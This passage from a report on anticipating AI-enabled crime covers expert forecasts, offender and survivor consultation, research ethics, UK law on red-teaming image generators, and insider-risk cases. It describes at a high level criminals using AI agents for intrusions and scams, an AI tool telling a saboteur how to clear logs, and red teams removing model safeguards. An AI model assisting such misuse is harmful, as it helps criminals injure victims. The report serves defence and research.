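Ekblom suggested in 1999 that criminals might develop software agents to look for loopholes in financial systems, and that they could misuse programs written to test security. A quarter of a century later, the espionage group misused such programs by connecting Claude to them. Ekblom made this prediction without consulting offenders, by comparing crime with biological evolution and military arms races. But he was deliberately speculating, and the same paper looks for ideas about theft prevention in limpets and lizards' tails, so it is easy to pick out the suggestion that came true in hindsight.

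Agents challenge an assumption in many scripts, which is that a complex crime needs several people. Cornish observed that different people often perform different scenes, so they need places to meet and ways to exchange information. Each of them may also give the others away. If each of n accomplices has a chance q of doing so, independently of the rest, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If each of five accomplices has a 10% chance of exposing the plan, it stays secret 59% of the time. If AI agents replace four of them, the figure rises to 90%. Police who rely on informants, or on spotting advertisements for accomplices, would have fewer chances to discover the crime.

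Agents create a different risk for the offender, however, because an AI company's records could contain most of the plan, while each accomplice may have known only part of it. The offender can avoid this risk by running a model privately, if a good enough one is available.

Agents can also work on several scenes at once, for example by researching one target while writing to another and sorting data from a third. A script that puts the scenes in a single line will then be wrong about how long the crime takes. How much more crime the same people can commit depends on the work that agents cannot do. Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law for a similar problem:

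S = 1 / ((1 − a) + a / s)

Here a is the share of the work that agents can help with, s is how many times faster people get through that share with agents, and S is how many times as much work they can do overall. In the scam compound where conversation made up an estimated 87% of the labour, agents that made conversation ten times faster would let the same staff handle about 4.6 times as many victims. Even if conversation took no time, they could handle only about 7.7 times as many, because people would still have to do the other 13% of the work.

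The calculation assumes that the rest of the work stays the same for each victim. If agents took over the conversations, people running such a scheme would have a strong reason to automate or hire out the remaining work, so advertisements for help with it might be an early sign of the change.

### The 2020 ranking of AI-enabled crimes

Another way to anticipate crime is to ask experts what they fear. University College London's *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020) describes a study at the university that identified 20 ways criminals could use AI over the next 15 years. The study was based on a two-day workshop in February 2019. The 31 guests were 14 academics, ten people from defence, the police and other public bodies, and seven from companies. The organisers' list of guests by occupation includes no offenders or former offenders. The crimes came from research papers,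 news reports and fiction, and the guests could add their own.

Small groups rated each crime for the harm it would do, the criminal's profit, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to defeat. Profit meant achieving the criminal's aim, whether that was money, terror or damage to someone's reputation. For each criterion, the groups arranged the crimes on a grid with room for only one at either extreme, so they could not rate everything as terrible. The organisers turned the positions into scores and combined them as follows:

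severity = min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit)

Because severity was the smaller of the two sums, a crime had to be both feasible and damaging to rank highly. A crime that scored 2 for achievability, 2 for difficulty of defeat, −1 for harm and 0 for profit would have a severity of −1, whereas adding all four scores would give 3.

The table compares some of the ratings with what had happened by 2026.

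| Crime | Rating | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation | Highest | Scammers sent generated videos of invented lovers |
| Tailored phishing | High | Spies and fraudsters used AI to research targets and write to them |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | No established pattern of attacks |
| Cyberattacks using machine learning | Medium | AI agents did most of the work in some intrusions |
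| Fraudulent AI products ("snake oil") | Medium | Some products sold to criminals were apparently ordinary chatbots with sinister names |
| Stalking and abuse by partners | Low | Men used altered sexual images against former partners |
| Burglary by small robots | Low | No established pattern |
| Forgery of art or music | Lowest | AI made convincing pictures and music, but not an old painting |

The experts did well where AI improved an already common crime. Their most serious omission was sexual images of adults or children. None of the 20 categories was about them, and the examples under impersonation concerned money, access to secure systems and public figures. Yet people had been posting sexual deepfakes online since at least 2017. Someone who had made such images, or a woman who had found herself in one, could have told the workshop about this crime.

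How the experts judged harm may have contributed. They generally rated crimes against one person lower than crimes that could affect many people at once. They put stalking near the bottom for this reason, although the organisers acknowledged that it could be extremely damaging. But a crime against one person at a time can still have very many victims if anyone with a phone can commit it.

The prediction about driverless vehicles has a different weakness. The organisers noted that an attacker would have to override the vehicle's safety systems, which takes more skill than driving an ordinary van into a crowd. The experts nevertheless rated the attack as highly achievable, because one person could use several vehicles without recruiting drivers. They may yet be right, since only about half of the 15 years has passed. But a threat modeller concerned with uplift would still want to know why an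 attacker would choose the harder method.

Burglars could have raised the same objection to the small robots, which were supposed to enter through letterboxes and cat flaps to fetch keys or open doors. The Texas burglars often found doors and windows unlocked. In this case, the experts gave a sensible rating without consulting burglars.

Forgery came last largely because making a digital image is very different from making a physical object that would fool an auction house. That is still a good argument for old paintings, but a much weaker one for music and digital pictures, where the file is the whole product.

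Some ratings were out of date by the time the study appeared. In *Import AI 210*, a newsletter about AI research, Clark (2020) observed that the experts had considered some crimes fairly hard because they needed good computer-written text. He wondered how much had changed since the release of models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. News of GPT-2 had broken during the workshop.

A success rate calculated from the table would be misleading, because the experts ranked their concerns without giving dates or probabilities. Even if a crime they rated highly never happened, that would not prove them wrong.

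### Hackers, students and patients

The centre that ran the workshop later consulted people with less conventional expertise. *The Future of Biotechnology Crime*, a 2022 study by Elgabry and colleagues, surveyed one group that worked in fields such as national security and another of "biohackers", who experiment with biotechnology outside institutions. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before each new round.

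Both groups expected criminals to attack the computer systems of hospitals and medical devices. The biohackers suggested more scenarios and held more varied views, which is evidence that they searched more widely but not that they predicted better. The study looked five years ahead, so researchers could begin to check its scenarios in 2027.

Elgabry, Nesbeth and colleagues (2025), in *BAKE*, applied a similar method to electronic sensors that patients swallow. They added one group of students and early-career researchers who had designed such devices in a competition, and another of patients with bowel disease.

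| Group | People | Suggested forms of crime | Suggestions per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and early-career researchers | 9 | 23 | 2.6 |
| Conventional experts | 5 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Biohackers | 3 | 18 | 6.0 |
| Patients | 6 | 13 | 2.2 |

The biohackers were the most productive per person, but measuring output per person favors small groups, because people in a large group are more likely to repeat one another. Three people are also too few to represent biohackers in general. Elgabry and colleagues accept that they cannot show their method produces more information, or more useful information, than other methods.

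Only four of the 74 suggestions reached consensus, which required more than 70% of a group to agree strongly. Two came from the students and two from the biohackers, a group of three who all had to agree strongly to meet the threshold. The four suggestions were that manufacturers would neglect security, companies would exploit patients' data, data would leak, and attackers would target the systems around the device. These are sensible but unsurprising. Requiring agreement tends to eliminate ideas that only one person had, which may be the new ones. Researchers who want new ideas should keep all 74 suggestions and find out which are feasible.

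Ethical hackers, who test systems with permission, can also help predict new kinds of misuse. Evidence to the UK Parliament describes involving them in a project that combined a Delphi study with a design competition. It cites earlier research in which researchers found that they could remotely change the treatment a patient received from an insulin pump, potentially causing an overdose. An expert could have suggested this in a survey, but someone had to test it to show that it was possible.

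None of this shows what offenders would add. Elgabry and colleagues chose the biohackers for their reputation and media coverage, not for having committed crimes. A hacker may know how to attack a device without knowing whether a criminal could make money from it.

### Four ways to anticipate misuse

The table compares the main methods. The entries are rough judgements, since the evidence for each method comes from different crimes.

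| Method | Novelty | Realism | Cost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts informed by offenders | Good for variations on known crimes | High for scenes they have experienced, lower for imagined ones | High, because researchers have to find people and check their accounts | Fewer, if offenders can reject steps that are not worth the trouble |
| Expert panels | Potentially high, unless the panel keeps only what it agrees on | Variable | Low | Many |
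| Red teams | High for technical weaknesses | High on whether a step works, low on whether criminals would bother | Moderate to high | Some attacks that work but that nobody uses |
| Incident monitoring | Low | High | Moderate, but continuous | Few, though warnings come after the first victims |

The makeup of an expert panel depends on how the organisers choose its members. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, a more conventional Delphi study of biological threats, used a literature review to identify experts. This should produce a well-informed panel, but it favours people who publish, so it is likely to miss criminals, who seldom do.

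False alarms deserve more attention than they usually get, because most imagined crimes never become common. Suppose a panel imagines 200 crimes, ten of which will be common within three years. An analyst flags eight of those ten, but also 38 (20%) of the other 190. Only eight of the 46 warnings (17%) are right. If former offenders reviewed the warnings and rejected half the false alarms, but also one of the real threats, seven of the remaining 26 (27%) would be right.

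If a company removed threats from its list because offenders rejected them, it would waste less effort but might miss an important one. Experienced offenders can be too sceptical about new methods. Hackers reviewing such a list in early 2025, for example, might have struck out reliable AI-written malware.

The methods work better in combination. For the fraud against shopping agents, a panel could suggest the crime and a red team could test whether the deception works. Former fraudsters could then say whether they would bother to try it, and an analyst could write the script and compare it with the first real incidents. It makes sense to interview the fraudsters late in this sequence, because interviews cost the most and there is no point in asking about a deception that does not work.

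### A fair trial

To test whether offenders improve threat models, researchers would have to compare models written with and without offenders' help and see which better matched later crimes. The 2022 biotechnology study comes close, since two different groups answered the same questions. But neither group took part as offenders, and the study did not compare the groups' forecasts with later events.

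Fraud would be a good subject for a trial, because police, banks and AI companies all keep records of it. Researchers could form teams of three analysts with similar experience and assign the teams at random to four groups.

| | Writes a crime script | Plans in its own way |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews people who have committed fraud | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Interviews fraud investigators | Group 3 | Group 4 |

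Every team would get the same background material, number of hours and amount of interview time. The interviews with investigators would help show whether any advantage from talking to offenders comes simply from talking to someone knowledgeable. The design would also separate the value of offenders' accounts from the value of crime scripts.

Each team would forecast new kinds of fraud for the following year. It would state who would commit the fraud, which step would be new, what evidence would count as proof that it had happened, and how probable it was. An independent body would lock the forecasts away before the year began. The researchers could then calculate a Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy:

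B = (1 / N) Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to forecast i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a team that answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. A team that gives a fraud a 70% probability adds 0.09 to the sum if the fraud happens and 0.49 if it does not.

Teams could score highly by predicting the obvious, such as that phishing will continue. The organisers should therefore combine the teams' suggestions into one list and have every team give a probability for each item. They should also record which team made each suggestion and count the new frauds that no team predicted.

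This second count matters because a long list will include more of the new kinds of misuse. Suppose 16 new kinds of fraud appear. One team had proposed ten and four came true, so 40% of its warnings were right and it foresaw 25% of the new frauds. Another had proposed 100 and eight came true, so only 8% of its warnings were right, but it foresaw half of the new frauds. A bank that can investigate only ten warnings would prefer the first team, while a government agency with a large staff might prefer the second.

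Judges who do not know which team made a forecast should decide whether it came true. They would have to allow for frauds that nobody noticed, especially those involving privately run models, and for the possibility that a good warning prevented the event it predicted. If a forecast revealed an urgent danger, the organisers would have to tell someone who could act on it, and the judges could then score the forecast on whether the weakness was real.

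With 40 teams, half of them interviewing offenders, the trial would have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation, the researchers would need about 128 teams, or 384 analysts. They could start with analysts working alone, which would require only 128 people, and test teams later if the interviews made enough difference to justify the expense.

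## The ethics of learning from offenders and survivors

A trial like this would send 64 teams to interview people who have committed fraud. Some would describe crimes the police don't know about, and a few might still be defrauding someone. The researchers would have to decide beforehand how to respond, because what they promise interviewees affects who will talk to them and how they can use the answers.

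### What a researcher can promise

The Canadian criminologists Ted Palys and John Lowman have long argued that researchers should keep what participants tell them confidential, even if a court orders them to disclose it. Offenders talk because they expect that it won't harm them, and one researcher who gives a name to the police can make it harder for everyone else to get interviews. The case for disclosure is strongest when a participant reveals that he is abusing a child. A researcher who keeps quiet then leaves that child in danger in the hope that the study will help other children, which it may not.

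Professional codes mostly fall between these positions. Under the British Psychological Society's code of research ethics, a more pressing duty, such as protecting someone from harm, can override confidentiality. Under the British Society of Criminology's statement of ethics, researchers should consider in advance when they might have to pass information to the authorities, and explain this when they ask for consent. Researchers can reasonably treat continuing crimes differently from past ones. Reporting a romance scam from ten years ago might lead to a conviction, but if the scam is still in progress, reporting it might also save the rest of the victim's money.

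Warning participants is fair to them, but it changes what they say. Once warned, they have good reason to leave out the names, dates and places that would let researchers check their accounts against police records. They may instead describe how they usually work, which is the kind of account that made the Texas burglars sound like careful planners.

The warning can also hide how many people are still offending. Suppose 40 of 100 fraudsters are still active, and the warning leads 30 of those 40 to say they have stopped. The study will report that 10% are active instead of 40%. In a 1995 review of experiments, Eleanor Singer and colleagues found that promises of confidentiality made people more willing to answer sensitive questions. Active fraudsters have more to lose than most survey respondents, so the effect on them may be larger. Researchers should publish the exact wording of their warnings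 so that readers can take this into account.

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will require some people in England to report child sex offences. The duty, which was not yet in force in late August 2026, applies to adults who do regulated work with children or other activities that the Act lists. They must tell the police or the local authority if they have reason to suspect an offence, however long ago it happened, and an offender's own disclosure can be reason enough. People with this duty must name those involved as far as they know, and doing so does not breach a promise of confidentiality.

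The duty to report does not obviously cover an academic who interviews adult fraudsters, but it might cover a youth worker who interviews people for a study. Failing to report could count towards barring the youth worker from working with children. Anyone who knowingly tries to stop the youth worker from reporting could go to prison for up to seven years. A project leader who insists that an interviewer keep a promise of confidentiality could therefore be in more legal trouble than the interviewer who obeys.

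Anonymous surveys avoid most of this, because researchers cannot report someone they cannot identify. Protect Children (Suojellaan Lapsia) ran an earlier survey of people searching for CSAM between July 2023 and June 2024. *What Drives Online Child Sexual Abuse Offending?* reports that 229 respondents, 29% of those who answered, said they would stop communicating with a child who did not want to talk. This implies that about 790 people answered a question about communicating with children. If any of them were in contact with a child at the time, the researchers had no way to find that child.

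The best defence of the survey is that its respondents would not otherwise have told anyone. Without it, the child would have been in the same danger, and child protection workers would not have learned what makes some offenders give up. This defence is convincing if somebody uses the answers to protect other children, but much less so if the answers stay in a report.

### Consent and payment

People who came across the survey during a search confirmed that they were over 18 and gave their consent before answering 37 questions. Every question included a "Prefer not to say" option. A research ethics committee at the University of Eastern Finland approved the plan two weeks before the survey opened. Respondents also received links to help, including ReDirection, the charity's online self-help programme for people who want to change their behaviour.

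Someone in the middle of such a search is poorly placed to weigh the risks of taking part. He may be aroused, ashamed or afraid that the police are behind the survey. He may also be 15, since the survey relied on people to give their true age. Checking ages would probably mean asking for identification, which would drive most people away and end the anonymity that protects them. Anonymity also makes it hard to withdraw later, because nobody can tell which answers to delete. Of the 5,394 people who responded, 845 (16%) said they had not been honest at all, so some of them probably did not take the consent form seriously either.

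Recruiting offenders in prison has a worse problem, because a prisoner may worry that refusing will count against him. Someone on the dark web can close the page without anyone knowing he was there, so the anonymous survey gave people a freer choice about whether to take part than many interviews do.

Suojellaan Lapsia also describes the survey as a way to reduce harm, because it interrupts a search and offers something else to do. Many respondents said it had made them stop and think, and the charity concludes that it was an effective barrier, at least in the short term. In the comments it quotes, several people wrote that they had never told anybody before, and some asked for help. But the comments come from people willing to answer the questions, and they do not show that anyone searched less afterwards.

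The survey could have made things worse for some people. 684 respondents (15%) said they searched for CSAM to manage their emotions, and the report mentions loneliness, depression and anxiety. One respondent felt some relief at having shared the problem, but also felt bad and lonely. If loneliness leads people to search, a questionnaire that makes them lonelier could prompt another search, so it is essential to offer help at that moment.

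An experiment could test whether the survey reduces harm or only records it. After blocking a search, the search engine could show some people a warning and a link to help, and others the same page with the survey added. It could then compare how many people in each group opened the self-help programme and how many searched for CSAM again during the same visit. Without this comparison, the charity can fairly claim only that it offered help, not that it reduced offending.

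Protect Children did not pay respondents, so it avoided another dispute, over whether offenders should be paid for taking part. Many people object to giving money to someone who has profited from hurting others, especially when the victims get nothing. The best argument for paying is that an interview takes the offender's time, and everyone else involved in the research earns a salary. A modest flat fee for that time seems defensible. But a study that pays only people who have misused a model in the past month gives someone who needs the money a reason to misuse one. A bank transfer or signed receipt can also reveal who took part.

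### What survivors know

Survivors can describe what offenders leave out, such as the extortion and control that victims reported in Flynn's study. They also know what happened after the offender lost interest, including which websites' operators ignored complaints and where the picture reappeared. Under part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that took effect on 29 June 2026, online services must have systems to take down non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report. Companies can measure how quickly they respond to the reports they receive, but they need survivors to explain why they gave up partway through the reporting form.

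AI has also widened the group of people worth consulting. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) describes a web page the Internet Watch Foundation found, which linked to AI models that could reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. People whose abuse ended years ago can therefore become victims again without meeting another offender. They may not know how the models work, but they can say whether they would want to be told about new images of themselves, and by whom.

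The evidence mostly supports asking survivors to take part. Some people would rather not ask, because describing abuse can bring back the distress, while others argue that deciding this on survivors' behalf takes away their control again. *Does It Hurt to Ask?* (Jaffe et al., 2015), a review of studies with more than 70,000 participants, found that questions about trauma upset some people at the time, but that participants generally valued taking part and did not regret it. However, those participants had all agreed to take part, and people who expected to find it unbearable may have refused. The review also covered research about trauma, not workshops in which a company shows survivors what its image generator can do.

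A company can consult survivors without listening to them, for example by inviting one survivor to comment on a product a week before release, too late to change anything important. It may also expect her to do this unpaid while everyone else in the room is on a salary. Survivors Voices, a British organisation run by survivors, warns in its charter that badly run consultation can repeat the dynamics of abuse. The US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration emphasises safety, openness and real choice in its guidance.

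An AI company should consult survivors early and explain which decisions are still open. Survivors should see the questions in advance and be able to leave without giving a reason. They rarely need to recount their own abuse to point out what is wrong with a reporting form. The company should pay them at least as much as it pays offenders or outside experts, and tell them afterwards what it changed and what it decided not to change.

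Consulting survivors separately from offenders protects the survivors, but the two groups overlap. Some respondents to the Finnish survey said they viewed CSAM to understand abuse they had suffered themselves. A researcher should not assume that a survivor has never harmed anyone, or treat having been abused as a reason for suspicion.

### Harm to the people who look

Researchers and moderators can also suffer from what they read and see. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said their work had damaged their mental health. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the British government planned a group to protect data, prevent leaks and support researchers who test models for illegal images.

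Sparing people from viewing images of abuse is more useful than supporting them afterwards. British border officers can scan a traveller's phone for images already in a police database, and the software alerts them to a match without showing them the picture. But this works only for known images. A model under test produces new ones, so testers need software that can detect abuse in images that aren't in a database, and someone has to check that the software works.

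Sampling can keep that checking to a minimum. Suppose the software passes 10,000 images as harmless, and a reviewer looks at 300 of them chosen at random. If none shows abuse, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% (3/300) of the 10,000 do. But that could still mean nearly 100 images, so a team that needs more certainty has to expose its reviewers to more material.

Text causes fewer legal problems but can still be distressing to read, especially when an offender describes a real victim. Mai and colleagues used a model to score the answers in their fraud tests, so people didn't have to read thousands of them. A model could similarly sort interview transcripts and flag the worst passages, so that readers are warned beforehand.

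### When a script becomes a manual

A crime script can teach readers how to commit the crime. Borrion wanted scripts to be complete and precise, as a good instruction manual is. Cornish's universal script prompts analysts to fill in steps that experienced offenders forget to mention, and those may be the steps a beginner would get wrong.

The strongest argument for publishing anyway is that offenders already share what they know, while the banks, schools and small companies that could stop them do not. According to the UK government's factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation found guides to making AI-CSAM in 2023, one of which offenders had shared widely on dark web forums. Keeping a script out of a journal would not have slowed the offenders on those forums. But a journal article is easier to find than a dark web forum and may be more reliable. Beginners who would not have known where to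 look are the most likely to benefit from it.

A useful test for each detail is whether it would change what a defender does. A bank needs to know that criminals recruit money mules at universities, but it can warn students without publishing the most persuasive recruitment message. Most defenders can work from a description of the stages of the crime, and the few who need more can get further details privately.

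The AI Security Institute released its fraud research in roughly this way. Mai and colleagues published their six stages and scoring scale but, for security reasons, left out the detailed account of how AI might help at each stage. The table extends their approach to crime scripts in general.

| Material | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Stages, types of people involved and preventive measures | Everyone |
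| Test questions and full results | Verified researchers, as with the institute's prompts |
| Details of how a model could help at each stage | The research team and the experts who check its work |
| Illegal images | Only people with legal authority to handle them |

Each restriction makes the work harder to check. Readers could notice that the institute's script had no separate stage for laundering money only because the institute had published the stage names. They cannot tell whether the unpublished details contain similar gaps. Restricted access also favours researchers at well-known institutions, who find it easiest to prove who they are.

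Researchers can publish some details later. Once a company has fixed a weakness in its safeguards, describing the weakness helps other developers and is of less use to offenders. Waiting for a fix does not work for open-weight models, because the company cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

Scripts about AI-CSAM also raise a legal problem. It is already an offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess advice on sexually abusing children. The 2026 Act will extend this to advice on creating abusive images with AI, though that change was not in force in late August 2026. A similar offence planned for Scotland has a defence for people who can prove a legitimate reason for having the material. A very detailed script could therefore put both its author and its readers at legal risk, and a student who downloaded it might have to explain why.

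### Testing models for illegal images

Testing an image generator can itself be a crime. In the House of Lords, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson accepted that testers could be prosecuted if they created illegal images (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) adds that developers therefore cannot identify when their safeguards fail or confirm that a fix has worked.

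Tests that might produce new abuse images need strict controls, because the images could leak or resemble a real child, and someone might become a tester in order to make them. Some people would object to any such test for these reasons. But if nobody may test a model before release, offenders will be the first to find out what it can do and will keep what they produce.

The British government chose controlled testing. The Act allows ministers to create, by regulation, a defence for authorised people who investigate whether a system was built to make illegal material or test whether it could be used to do so. The defence could cover sexual images of children, extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without consent. Ministers could charge fees, attach conditions to each authorisation and make breaking them a crime punishable by a fine. According to the UK government's *New law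 to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation.

This power took effect on 29 June 2026, but it does not authorise anyone by itself. Ministers first have to make the regulations, get Parliament's approval, and then authorise each tester. Until then, a developer who creates an illegal image cannot rely on the new defence, even if the test was careful and well meant. The power also does not require testing, so a company that would rather not know what its model can do may not apply. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners wanted the government to do more.

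Red teams that study sexual images of adults face a further complication, because since the same day it has been an offence to make, adapt or supply a tool for generating intimate images of people. The Act does not list this offence among those its testing defence can cover. A red team that modified a model to test how easily its safeguards could be removed might therefore have to rely on the offence's own defences, such as proving that it acted to prevent or investigate crime.

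Publishing a model carries a different risk. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) applies German criminal law to hypothetical cases in which someone uses a model to create CSAM. The team, which included prosecutors who specialise in cybercrime, concluded that the user is normally the main offender. But a researcher responsible for the model may also be liable for assisting, depending on intent, technical expertise and safeguards such as content moderation. Because German criminal law punishes only individuals, the researcher's company or university could not be held criminally liable instead.

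These conclusions come from reading statutes, and a court might disagree. They still suggest that a researcher who removes a model's safeguards for an experiment should think hard before posting it online, even for colleagues. Keeping the model on a closed system would make it much harder for others to misuse.

Developers can do some of the work at less legal risk by checking training data against lists of known abuse images and by testing, with image generation switched off, whether a model refuses a request. But a refusal test measures only the first safeguard and cannot show what the model would produce if that safeguard failed.

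## The risk of giving people with a history of abuse inside access

A company can learn from people who have committed abuse by interviewing them, which need not give them any access. Employing them may give them a great deal. Insider risk, the chance that someone with authorised access uses it to cause harm, therefore depends on how a person is involved as well as on who they are.

| Level of involvement | What the person can see or use | Harm this makes possible |
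|---|---|---|
| Research interview | The interviewer's questions | False information, and hints about what the company does not know |
| Advisory panel | Draft plans and the other members | Warning offenders about new safeguards, or contacting survivors on the panel |
| Outside red team | A model under test, sometimes with weaker safeguards | Keeping or selling an attack that works |
| Contractor | Whatever systems the contract covers | Copying or destroying data, including customers' data |
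| Employee with sensitive access | Unreleased models, safeguard details or abuse reports | Stealing a model, weakening a safeguard, or finding a victim |

Few employees need all three kinds of access in the last row. Someone who works on unreleased models could copy one that has no safeguards yet. Someone who knows how much activity triggers an account ban could tell a scammer how to stay below the limit. Abuse reports contain victims' names, messages and pictures, so a person who reads them could trace a victim or warn an offender that somebody has reported him. Job titles don't reliably show how much damage a person could do, because a contractor who maintains a database may be able to do more than most permanent staff.

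### What a former offender could add

Offenders can pass on most of their practical knowledge in an interview. Working with them more closely mainly saves time. A former fraudster on a design team can object to a bad idea on the day someone suggests it, without waiting for a researcher to ask the right question. He may also persuade other offenders to talk, just as a former offender recruited active burglars for the researchers in St Louis.

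Work can also help people stop offending. *Work as a Turning Point in the Life Course of Criminals* (Uggen, 2000) analysed an American programme that gave jobs to randomly chosen people with criminal records. The jobs reduced reoffending among those aged 27 or older but made no clear difference to younger people. The jobs were basic and low-paid, so the study supports employing former offenders but is not evidence for giving them sensitive access.

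Some people with a history of abuse will offend again, which is the obvious argument against giving them inside access. Old contacts may also ask them for favours, and a former accomplice can threaten to reveal a past that the employer doesn't know about. That threat is much weaker once the employer knows, which is a good reason to make it safe for applicants to be honest. Public trust is harder to protect. A woman may not report an altered picture of herself if she thinks that a man convicted of a similar offence could open the file.

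As access increases, these risks grow much faster than the benefits. Someone who knows how romance scammers choose their targets, for example, can explain it without seeing any real abuse reports.

### How the risk of reoffending falls

In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, Blumstein and Nakamura (2009) asked how long someone has to go without another arrest before an old arrest stops predicting a new one. They followed about 88,000 people first arrested as adults in New York State in 1980. For each later year, they calculated the hazard, the chance of a new arrest among people not yet rearrested.

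The risk of another arrest was highest soon after the first arrest and then declined. For people first arrested at 18, it fell to the level of the general population of the same age after 3.8 years if the first arrest was for burglary, 4.3 years for aggravated assault and 7.7 years for robbery. This is a lenient standard, because the general population includes other people with criminal records.

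*The Predictive Value of Criminal Background Checks* (Bushway, Nieuwbeerta and Blokland, 2011) compared people convicted in the Netherlands with people who had no convictions. Young people with a first conviction took about ten years to fall to the same risk of a new conviction as people with none, and older people took less time. People with long records took more than 20 years or never reached it. A single waiting period will therefore be too long for some applicants and too short for others.

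The risk of sexual reoffending also falls with time. *High-Risk Sexual Offenders May Not Be High Risk Forever* (Hanson et al., 2014) combined 21 samples totalling 7,740 people. Of those a standard assessment classed as high-risk, 22% committed another recorded sexual offence within five years of release. Of the high-risk people who had gone ten years without one, 4.2% did so in the next five years.

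But such studies count only the offences that reach the authorities, and many victims of sexual offences never go to the police. Flynn and colleagues interviewed ten perpetrators of sexualised deepfake abuse, none of whom had faced legal consequences, so a study based on official records would have missed that offence in all ten cases.

The risk of reoffending is even harder to judge for computer crime. Long-term studies of people convicted of it are scarce, and victims may not notice a theft of data or know who committed it. Eight years without an arrest is also weaker evidence for a hacker who has been kept away from sensitive systems than for someone who burgled houses at 18 and still walks past houses every day, because the hacker has not had the same opportunity to reoffend.

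### The Akhter brothers

An American court convicted twins Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter in 2015, when they were 23. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Twin Brothers Sentenced for Wire Fraud*, their crimes included conspiring to commit wire fraud and to break into a government computer. Muneeb received 39 months in prison and Sohaib 24.

Opexus, which supplies software to more than 45 federal agencies, hired Muneeb in October 2023 and Sohaib in March 2024. The company told CyberScoop (*Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*) that its background checks covered the previous seven years and so missed the brothers' convictions, although anyone could have found news reports of the convictions by searching for their names. Opexus fired both men on 18 February 2025, after learning of their past.

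The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) alleges that both brothers tried to connect to the company's network five minutes after the firing. The company had already disabled Sohaib's account, but Muneeb's still worked, and prosecutors say he deleted about 96 databases of government information within an hour. They also say that he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs, and that the brothers used the tool whenever they did not know the right database command. This is a small example of uplift for people who already had the necessary access.

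Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. Sohaib signed a plea agreement the same day but changed his mind partway through the hearing. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) that prosecutors could use his signed statement of facts at his trial, which was due to start on 4 May. The Justice Department's case page, last updated on 10 July, lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026 without specifying which brother it is for, and records no verdict for Sohaib. This report therefore treats the indictment's claims about him as allegations.

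Opexus hired both men between eight and nine years after their convictions, so the ten-year check it now uses would have caught them. But if they applied today, a ten-year check that counts from conviction would miss them. Counting from release would make more sense, since research on reoffending measures how long people have stayed out of trouble after release. Given the length of Muneeb's sentence, even a seven-year check would probably have caught him if it had counted from release.

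He may also have committed crimes during his years without a conviction. The indictment accuses him of using another person's identity in August 2022, more than a year before Opexus hired him, though this was not among the charges he admitted. Sohaib's vetting may have been incomplete when he started. According to Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), he told Bloomberg that the company had hired him on the understanding that he would get the security clearances he needed.

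Opexus's firing of the brothers over old convictions probably explains the timing of the deletions, but not everything else they are accused of. Prosecutors say Sohaib passed on the password to a victim's email account more than two weeks before the firing. They also say Muneeb copied about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network and used them for months to get into people's email, airline and hotel accounts.

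### The incident responders

In 2023, Ryan Goldberg, Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino carried out ransomware attacks despite having the kind of work record that employers look for. Goldberg managed incident response at Sygnia, a company that helps organisations recover from cyberattacks. Martin and Martino negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims at DigitalMint, another such company. For their attacks, the three men used software from a gang called BlackCat, which received 20% of any ransom. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* reports that one victim paid about $1.2 million.

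Martino also betrayed five of his employer's clients by telling BlackCat how much their insurance would cover and what they were prepared to pay. All five paid, for a total of $75.3 million according to CyberScoop's *Former incident responders sentenced to 4 years in prison*, and Martino took a share. This did far more harm than the attacks the men ran themselves, and he could do it only because of his job.

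Prosecutors charged Goldberg and Martin in October 2025 and Martino in March 2026. All three pleaded guilty. Goldberg and Martin each received four years in prison in spring 2026, and Martino received 70 months in July, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

Screening for past convictions would probably not have caught any of them. The Justice Department's announcements of the sentences mention no earlier convictions, and Martino had worked for several well-known security companies. Yet CyberScoop reports that court records indicate he was already committing crimes when DigitalMint hired him in 2022.

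Other checks might have worked better, but not by much. Goldberg allegedly told the FBI that he took part to get out of debt, according to CyberScoop's *Prosecutors allege incident response pros used ALPHV/BlackCat*. A credit check might have revealed the debt, but it would also have flagged many honest people who owe money. A check done only at hiring would miss anyone who got into debt later.

### How much screening can remove

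An invented company shows why screening for convictions may do so little. It has 1,000 staff, ten of whom have convictions. In a year, 2% of those ten cause a serious incident, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. The expected numbers of incidents are

10 × 0.02 = 0.2 from people with convictions

990 × 0.005 = 4.95 from people without

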